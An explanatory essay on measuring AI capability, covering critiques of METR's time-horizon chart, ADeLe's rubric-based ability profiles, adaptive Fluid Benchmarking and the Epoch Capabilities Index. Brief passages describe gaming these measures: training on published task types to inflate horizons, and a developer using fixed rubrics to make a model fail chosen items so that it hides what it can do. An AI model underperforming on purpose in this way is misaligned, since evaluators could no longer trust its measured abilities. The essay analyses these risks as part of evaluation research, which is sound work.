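On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

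### Is a longer task a harder one?

The time horizon depends on a link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for an AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, objected to that link in *The latest AI scaling graph*, soon after the first chart appeared. He praised the care that had gone into the tasks but called the premise flawed. One of the tasks, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. That figure measures how much work the task is for a person, and it isn't obvious that the same parts are hard for a language model.

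On average, though, the time a task takes humans is strongly linked to models' success on METR's software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in success rates averaged over models. It is unclear whether the link is equally strong for tasks of every length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks of version 1.1, using results from 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, f, which could bend but never fall:

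log-odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ t)

The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that flat section, how long a task takes people barely predicts how hard it is for an AI. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

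To check that the bend wasn't just an artefact of a flexible fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both the curve above and a fuller model that also gives each task its own difficulty predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Their straight-line version used a single slope for all AIs, which METR had found in its March note to predict best among the alternatives it compared.

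Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era. The reanalysis moved some of these systems' estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave nearly the same estimates, so the reanalysis changes the results for 2023 and 2024 more than those for the latest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

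They also noticed a coincidence in their fuller model, which estimates an ability for each AI without using hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show ability well, but with slightly wrong labels on its axis between 2 and 30 minutes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for comparison, measures ability without tying it to any outside unit. Gregory Lewis makes the broader objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of heating. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart shows that horizons are growing exponentially, but not how fast capability is growing.

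Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the rough straight line should continue past the 30 hours that their data cover, and tasks longer than a day could introduce new bends. The gain from a 20-hour horizon to a 40-hour one might be large or trivial, and a straight-line fit would not show which. They also note that the link between human time and AI success does not always hold in other kinds of work, since METR found only a low correlation when it tried the method on video-understanding tasks.

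### Half the tasks, or half the attempts?

A 50% success rate at some length could mean that an agent completes each task of that length half the time, or that it always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR says the truth is in between and gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the others. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

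Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If attempts were independent and the fitted success rates correct, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. The expected share is as high as 60% because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI.

Running the same task again therefore adds little information, and more precise horizons require more tasks. Much of what an agent can do must also depend on something other than task length. An agent can easily do one task that takes a person two hours and be unable to do another that takes just as long. To explain the difference, graders have to look at what the tasks demand, for instance with a written rubric.

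Some models have done better on longer tasks than on shorter ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 0% success rate on tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours. Kwa and colleagues report that the same model completed some tasks that take more than four hours. The 2-to-4-hour range contained only about six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity.

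Chance could also explain this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on the original suite, so with a slope of 0.6 it should complete about 28% of tasks in the middle of that range. If each of six tasks is all or nothing, it would fail all six about one time in seven.

More recently, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four RE-Bench tasks, each with a listed length of eight hours. The fitted curve predicts success rates that high only for tasks of about an hour or less. The RE-Bench tasks require a measurable improvement, such as faster code, and METR observes that Opus 4.6 seems especially good at such work. When METR excluded all publicly available tasks, including these four, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. METR thinks the drop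 mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon estimate.

A thin range is also open to manipulation. As shash42 points out, METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and for most models the 50% horizon changes by no more than 5 to 10% when METR calculates it from only those tasks. This suggests that leaked answers have little effect on the horizon, but it doesn't rule out training on similar tasks, which would raise scores on both private and public tasks.

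### How good are the human times?

METR's formula treats each task's length as exact, but people vary a great deal in how long they take. In its March note, METR estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. A task listed at eight hours based on an estimate might really be a two-hour task.

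Errors like these probably give the strongest models credit for longer tasks than they completed, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated. METR's tentative correction would shorten the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. A cruder check, which capped every task length at eight hours, shortened recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

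In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an independent analysis published on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by 14%. The analysis also included failed human attempts. Leaving these out makes tasks look too short, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish. Including them lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. This correction is about as large as METR's tentative one but goes in the opposite direction.

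Errors in task length affect the trend much less than the individual horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged.

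An error that differs between short and long tasks would change the estimated growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. The public data can't show whether this happened, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test it. Kwa and colleagues may already have seen an error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes with estimated human times. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same period on their own tasks. They suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates were too low for the easier fixes in particular.

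The human times matter even more when comparing AI systems with people directly. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different kind of horizon, the task length at which a model's success curve crosses that of METR's human test takers. People fail long tasks too, and by this measure Claude had basically caught up with them. But if people with better incentives had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes. METR has acknowledged that its test takers' incentives were not ideal. Its standard horizon is less exposed to this problem because it uses people only to set task lengths and doesn't depend on how often they failed.

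### Fifty per cent is a low bar

When Mythos Preview reached the top of the chart in May, some commentators took it as a sign that AI had become too capable to measure. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had reached the top only at 50% success. The same tasks would leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% success and more at 95%, and reliability is the main weakness of these systems in practice.

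He is right that an 80% horizon lies further from the end of the suite, but it isn't automatically more trustworthy, because it depends strongly on the slope of the fitted curve. In METR's March note, using other reasonable curves lengthened recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and shortened their 50% horizons by at most 35%.

METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon partly because doing so would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. The results would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. In the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. To measure a 99% success rate to within half a percentage point, a tester would need about 400 tasks of roughly that length, which is more than METR's whole suite. If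 one in fifty of them had a faulty scorer, no agent could score above 98%, and the 99% horizon would not exist. METR also cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. That is a reasonable guess, but it gives little indication of how long those horizons are. An employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 can't get the 99% horizon from METR's chart.

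### Clean tasks and messy work

Other critics think the tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on differences between the tasks and real work that METR had already listed. A program must be able to score every task, so few are open-ended. No task involves other agents, few require the test taker to economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

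Kwa and colleagues had tested the first of these concerns. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they were improving at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. This is good evidence that progress isn't confined to the cleanest tasks in the suite, but weaker evidence about office work, since even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR accepts that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and it has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the results as a whole instead of running tests on them. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

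By late 2026, critics could draw on data from inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than predicted. Naam mainly criticizes the extrapolation. METR's measurements could be accurate for its own tasks even if the forecasts are badly wrong about everyday work.

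METR's November update moves towards such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, although METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the results.

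Tests like these are hard to put on a time scale. Human time works as a measure of difficulty when everyone can agree that a task is finished, but two researchers may each spend a week on an evaluation and only one may produce something useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks without a clear way to check the result.

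## ADeLe: grading tasks by written rubrics

Two tasks might take a person equally long even though one needs obscure chemistry and the other a long chain of logic, and a single number for difficulty doesn't show this difference. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a test battery in which every item is rated on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

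### What the levels mean

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. Volume is how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten easy sums marked as a single question have a higher volume than one easy sum, but require the same level of quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

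Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, a category with no upper limit. On the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 2 in middle school, level 3 in high school, level 4 in an undergraduate degree, and level 5 in graduate study or beyond.

Zhou and colleagues wanted levels to be comparable across scales, so they adopted a rule of thumb that at least 95% of random groups of 10^L people should include someone who can solve an item of level L. That works out at about three solvers per 1,000 people for level 3 and about three per 100,000 for level 5. They used the rule to guide the writing of the rubrics but did not count solvers, so real populations may not fit it.

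### How a language model applies a rubric

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the items. For each item and scale, it received the rubric, which describes every level and gives three example tasks for each, followed by the item. It then had to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. One item asks for the new length of a 4-by-6-centimetre picture enlarged to a width of 10 centimetres. Both GPT-4o and the human raters gave it a 2 for knowledge of the formal sciences.

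To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed; otherwise they used the majority rating. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when their ratings vary as much as random ones would. Values above 0.7 usually count as good. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before the discussions, and GPT-4o agreed with their final ratings at 0.86. Agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression.

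The supplement to the *Nature* version, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), includes some of the worst disagreements between the human raters and GPT-4o. For a multiple-choice question on the results of fertilisation, the human raters gave applied science a 0 and GPT-4o gave it a 4. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human raters almost as well (0.83) as GPT-4o did, so the method doesn't depend on one model's quirks. But the human raters were also the researchers who developed the method. Their agreement shows that informed readers can apply the rubrics consistently, but it doesn't show that the levels capture what makes an item hard.

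### From success curves to an ability profile

The battery has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, including law-school admission tests, olympiad mathematics, chemistry and medical calculations. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on it: six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models and four small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Overall scores ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, to 84% for o1.

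They then drew 18 success curves for each model, one per scale. Few items make only one kind of demand, so for level 3 on a given scale, for example, they used every item rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. The model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Strictly, it is the area under the curve, which gives the same result if the curve starts near 100%. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

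On natural science, for example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 62% on 3,785 items, and its ability was 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be unchanged. Item response theory usually needs results from many models, whereas an ADeLe profile needs results from only one and doesn't change when more models are tested.

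A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were clearly better at logic and mathematics, and also at identifying relevant information and at social reasoning, though the social reasoning result comes from only about 300 items.

The thinking behind the profiles is older than current language models. In 1937, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined ability by a 50% chance of success. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and one of ADeLe's senior authors, argued in 2017 that AI evaluation should measure abilities, by relating a system's success to the difficulty of what it attempts, instead of counting successes on particular tasks. In 2019, he and Karina Vold listed 14 abilities meant to apply to both people and machines. Tolan and colleagues turned the list into a rubric in 2021, but it recorded only whether a task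 needed each ability. ADeLe adapts seven of the 14, splits some of them and replaces the yes-or-no answers with levels.

### Predicting success on a new item

Suppose a system must answer an undergraduate chemistry question written in plain words. The example below is adapted from Zhou and colleagues and uses four scales instead of 18. The last column applies the one-parameter formula to each scale separately, as in their simplest prediction method.

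| Scale | System's ability | Item's demand | Chance of success on this scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Natural science | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Social reasoning | 2 | 0 | 88% |

The profile suggests that the system will fail, and why: it has middle-school science and the question needs a degree. To get a single prediction, the method combines the chances p₁ to p₄ with a generalised mean:

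S = [(p₁^r + p₂^r + p₃^r + p₄^r) / 4]^(1/r)

The full version has 18 such terms and one for guessing. With r = 0.25, the value that worked best, the example gives 57%. That is far too high if the system can't answer the question without the chemistry. Averaging lets strengths offset a weakness that should make the system fail, and it also lowers the estimate for poor spatial reasoning, which the question doesn't require.

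For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to predict success from an item's 18 demands and its unguessability. This is their main method, and it doesn't require them to choose a formula. They compared it with two predictors that read the item's text: another random forest using averaged word vectors, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose. The *Nature* supplement adds a simpler predictor, in which GPT-4o rates each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

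The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Predictor | New items from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
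| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, the random forest trained on the demands predicted success as well as the fine-tuned model did. It took four seconds to train on a laptop chip, while the fine-tuned model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The random forest did better on unfamiliar material. Its predicted probabilities were also closer to the real success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

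ADeLe's detailed ratings have a big advantage over a single difficulty rating on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar benchmarks (the last row of the table) the lead shrinks to 0.05. For two of the six reasoning models, the single rating was slightly better. Much of what carries over to a new benchmark therefore seems to be information about an item's overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the battery, whose 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and they expect broader coverage to help.

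### What benchmarks really contain

Rating a benchmark's items also shows what it tests before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues say a benchmark lacks sensitivity if it covers only a narrow band of levels on the ability it is supposed to measure, and lacks specificity if it also makes heavy demands on other abilities. They found that three tests of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, lacked sensitivity. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning lacked specificity, because its items also require considerable competence on nearly every other scale.

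Because ADeLe's scales are fixed, they can also reveal when a benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, which Sun and colleagues' rescaled measures could not. ADeLe rates most MATH-500 items at levels 2 and 3 for reasoning, so a high score on the benchmark is evidence of moderate reasoning ability at most.

Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why some papers conclude that language models can reason and others that they can't. One of the DeepSeek-based models scored 62% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13% on the hard half. The easy problems mostly require reasoning at around level 3, and the hard ones at around level 4. The model's ability is close to those levels, where its success curve is steepest, so a modest rise in demand lowers its score sharply.

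Harder versions of a benchmark don't always require more of the ability it is meant to test. RIMO, another olympiad set, has one version that requires numerical answers and one that requires proofs. The RIMO paper attributes models' lower scores on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning. But the ratings for reasoning barely differ between the two versions, while the proofs require much more verbal expression and are graded by a different method.

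### Tracking progress beyond the top of the scale

By 2026, profiles existed for 21 models. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorted the scales into ten groups and plotted the profiles against release dates. The best models' abilities rose at a roughly steady rate in every group except possibly attention. The Lab also used success rates on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test, to estimate the profile of a 13- or 14-year-old at about the top fifth of the range. Language models overtook that student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in every group where a comparison was possible.

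The volume scale can be compared with METR's time horizon. Above the lowest levels, each level represents ten times as much human working time as the level below, and level 5 starts at about 16 hours. A steady rise in levels therefore means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can handle, which METR also found. This is only rough support for METR's finding, because METR timed people on most of its tasks, whereas GPT-4o estimated volume by reading each item.

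A bigger problem is that version 1.0 has no items rated above level 5, so ability estimates above that level are extrapolations. By 2026, both the trend and at least one model had passed 5 on every scale. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of items at level 3 and 90% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about level 11. If the success rate at level 5 were 85% instead, the curve would cross 50% at about level 8. On the volume scale, that change of five percentage points would make a thousandfold difference in human time.

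When fitting the curves, Zhou and colleagues also assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give that assumption as much weight as all the real data. Both of these curves are close to zero by then, so the assumption does little to distinguish them. This is an ordinary ceiling effect, which arises because the items reach only a limited difficulty even though the scale has no upper limit. To fix this, Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+, along with harder items to fill those levels.

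The tracking data have other limits. All the items are text questions that models answer without tools, and Anthropic's Claude models are missing.

### Do the demands describe what is hard for a model?

People wrote the rubrics, and they may have missed some of what makes a task hard for a model. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns that a model may pass a test of understanding other minds by matching it to similar tasks in its training data. If so, its success might not carry over to new situations. The atypicality scale is meant to address this, but the annotator has to guess how common an item is without seeing the training data.

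The best evidence for the demand ratings is that they predict success. Zhou and colleagues examined each scale using only the items on which it had the highest rating, and found that models succeeded less often as demand rose on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception was spatial reasoning, for which the battery has few demanding items. This pattern is good evidence that the ratings track difficulty for models, but weaker evidence that they do so for the reasons the rubrics give. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, with no information about the abilities an item needs, still reached 0.74 on familiar tasks.

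The way the profiles are calculated also introduces errors. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a system with ability 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science. It fails an item that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, almost certainly because of the natural science. The method counts the failure against formal science, because that demand is higher, and leaves the item out of the natural-science curve. It also treats an item rated 5 for logic and low on the other scales the same as one rated 5 on every scale, though the second is surely harder. These errors most affect models with uneven abilities, which are the ones a profile should be most useful for.

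### Are there really 18 scales?

Zhou and colleagues consider two scales distinct if an item could rate high on one and low on the other. Most pairs clearly meet this criterion, with low or moderate correlations across the battery. Two correlations are above 0.8, and both involve the scale for learning and abstraction.

Although the 18 scales are distinct in principle, prediction works almost as well with fewer. Using six of the 19 numbers, Zhou and colleagues got 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 0.84 and 0.75 for the full set. They keep the full list because the most useful scales differed between model families, and a scale may look useless now only because it has too few items. That is reasonable for a battery meant to last, but for now the separate abilities in a profile are less well established than its overall level.

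### Does a fixed rubric avoid circularity?

If difficulty is defined as the failure rate of a pool of models, then the claim that models fail hard items is partly true by definition. Rubrics written in advance largely avoid this problem, because an item's level does not depend on how many models solve it. Lower success at higher levels is therefore an empirical finding, and it did not hold for spatial reasoning.

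ADeLe still depends partly on test takers. The rule about groups of 10^L people defines a level by how many people would fail, although the human population changes far more slowly than the population of AI models. Model results also affected which items are in the battery, because Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which leading models scored below 75% and dropped items when two AI graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer.

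GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the models tested, so it might have rated items as demanding because it couldn't solve them, but the evidence is against this. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models even when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating. Its disagreements with the human raters were also almost unrelated to its own failures, with an average correlation of −0.06, although this test had only 50 items per scale.

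Zhou and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could use published, fixed rubrics to decide which items a model should fail, and so give it a believable profile that hides what it can do.

### Tracking a portfolio of features

ADeLe's scales come from theories of cognition. Fulcrum's *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes a more open-ended approach, in which testers record many properties of each task and find out which ones matter. If difficulty turns out to be related to a property that the main measure leaves out, testers should check how well their tasks cover the range of that property too. For example, recording each task's subject as well as its length would have made it obvious that cybersecurity contests were clustered among the two-to-four-hour tasks in METR's original suite. But a property can look irrelevant just because the existing tasks hardly vary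 in it, so the tasks have to be diverse before the portfolio can show what they lack.

Some properties may not work like demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings in work on measuring propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks. In ADeLe's model, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but Zhou and colleagues note that too much or too little of a trait like risk-taking is generally bad. A system might therefore do best with a moderate amount of the trait, even though its success still falls steadily as the demands on its abilities rise.

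## Choosing items to fit the model, and joining separate tests on one scale

ADeLe's battery has more than 16,000 items, and many of them are so easy or so hard for a given model that testers learn little from its answers. Testers can cover a wide range of difficulty without giving every item to every model. They can choose each model's items as the test goes along, which is called adaptive testing, or they can give different models different benchmarks and work out afterwards how the scales relate.

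Adaptive testing is more than a century old. The French psychologist Alfred Binet published his first intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905, and later grouped its tasks by the age at which most children could do them. An examiner started near the child's level, moved to easier or harder tasks depending on the answers, and stopped when the child kept failing. Computers later made it practical to choose every item this way, using item response theory.

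### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues adapted this approach to language models and called it Fluid Benchmarking. Before the test, a program fits the two-parameter model to the past results of many language models, which gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination. When a new language model takes the test, the program keeps these values fixed and runs a loop.

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far. (Before the first answer, assume an average ability.)
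2. Calculate how much information each unused item would provide at that ability, and give the model the item that provides the most.
3. Score the answer and go back to step 1. Stop when the model has answered a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

After one right answer, the best-fitting ability would be plus infinity, as it is for any perfect score. The estimate therefore also uses a prior, an assumption about how likely different abilities are before the test begins. In the example below, the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pool has five items.

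| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | Information at ability 0 | at 0.49 | at 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | **0.56** | used | used |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | **0.78** | used |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.18 | **0.50** |

The program starts with item B. The model gets it right, so the estimate rises from 0 to 0.49 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.82. Item D now provides the most information. The model solves it despite a predicted chance of only 26%, which raises the estimate to 1.12 and cuts the standard error to 0.66. The program then gives the model item E, which it gets wrong. The estimate drops only to 1.01, because the model's predicted chance of solving E was just 15%, and the standard error falls to 0.60.

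Item C's difficulty almost exactly matched the ability estimate after the first answer, but the program skipped it because its discrimination was low. The model's raw score of two out of three means little by itself, because the program tends to give each model items that the model has a roughly even chance of solving. Only the ability estimates can be compared between models.

### Better results from fewer items

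Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on models during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They evaluated six open models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of each. The six benchmarks were ARC Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both common sense), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The item parameters came from 102 other models on a public leaderboard.

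To measure validity, they ranked models on two benchmarks of the same ability, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and checked how far apart the ranks were. To measure noise, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a model's results from one checkpoint to the next, and divided the total by the net change over the whole run. This figure is close to 1 for a model that improves steadily. Lower values are better on both measures.

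| Method | Rank distance: 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Noise: 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The gain in validity came mostly from replacing the percentage with an ability estimate. With 500 items, adaptive selection added almost nothing to that gain. But it cut noise by more than half, with 100 items and with 500, whereas ability estimates from random items were hardly steadier than percentages. This helps explain an earlier complaint that item response theory makes benchmark results noisier. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in tinyBenchmarks, a method that uses item response theory with a fixed set of 100 items. Its noise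 score was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for percentages on 100 random items.

On MMLU, Fluid Benchmarking beat random sampling on both measures with a fiftieth of the items. It also selected far fewer mislabelled items. A random set of 100 contained 0.75 on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Wrong labels tend to give an item low discrimination, which makes the method less likely to choose it.

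Adaptive tests also saturated more slowly. During the last 30% of the training of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the percentage of 500 random HellaSwag items it answered correctly stayed about the same, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptive items kept rising. The number of items needed to test a model can also change during training. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test as soon as the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

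### What adaptive tests miss

An adaptive test skips items that a model should find easy. A model with ability 3 has a predicted success rate of 99.8% on an item with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1.5. The item gives about a hundredth as much information about this model as it would about a model with ability −1, so the program will almost never choose it. But strong models do sometimes fail easy tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on some of METR's shortest ones. If a model failed 3% of easy items, an adaptive test would give it the same result as if it failed none.

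A tester who cares about reliability can add a random sample of easy items. If the true failure rate on those items is 3%, the tester needs about 100 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Adding that many would triple the length of a 50-item adaptive test and undo much of the reduction in items.

The method also depends on the models that supplied the item parameters. Item difficulties can change with the pool of models, and this affects an adaptive test more than a fixed one, because the program uses the difficulties to choose items as well as to score them. The program also tends to choose items with high estimated discrimination. Some of those estimates will be too high by chance, which will make the standard error too small. Hofmann and colleagues tested models fairly similar to the 102 that supplied the parameters. They left out models that had further training after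 pretraining, as nearly all the models people use have had, but they expect the method to work for those too.

The pool may not have enough suitable items for the strongest models. Items that none of the earlier models solved all get about the same maximum estimated difficulty, although some may be much harder than others. A stronger model reaches these items quickly, and the program then has no basis for choosing among them. If the hardest items in a pool have difficulty 3 and discrimination 1.5, a model with ability 3 would need about 45 of them for a standard error of 0.2, and a model with ability 6 would need about 1,000. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the parameters regularly with results from newer models, but if those models solve everything, someone has to write harder items.

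### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead uses existing scores. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks, and no model has to take them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used the two-parameter model, treating each benchmark as a single item, so each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and each AI model gets a single capability value.

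Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 50% on X and 20% on Y. Its capability equals X's difficulty and is ln 4 / 0.1, or about 14 points, below Y's difficulty, so Y is about 14 points harder than X. If an old model that took only X and a new model that took only Y both scored 50%, the new model's capability is about 14 points higher. The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

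A benchmark's slope depends on how widely its items vary in difficulty. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML.

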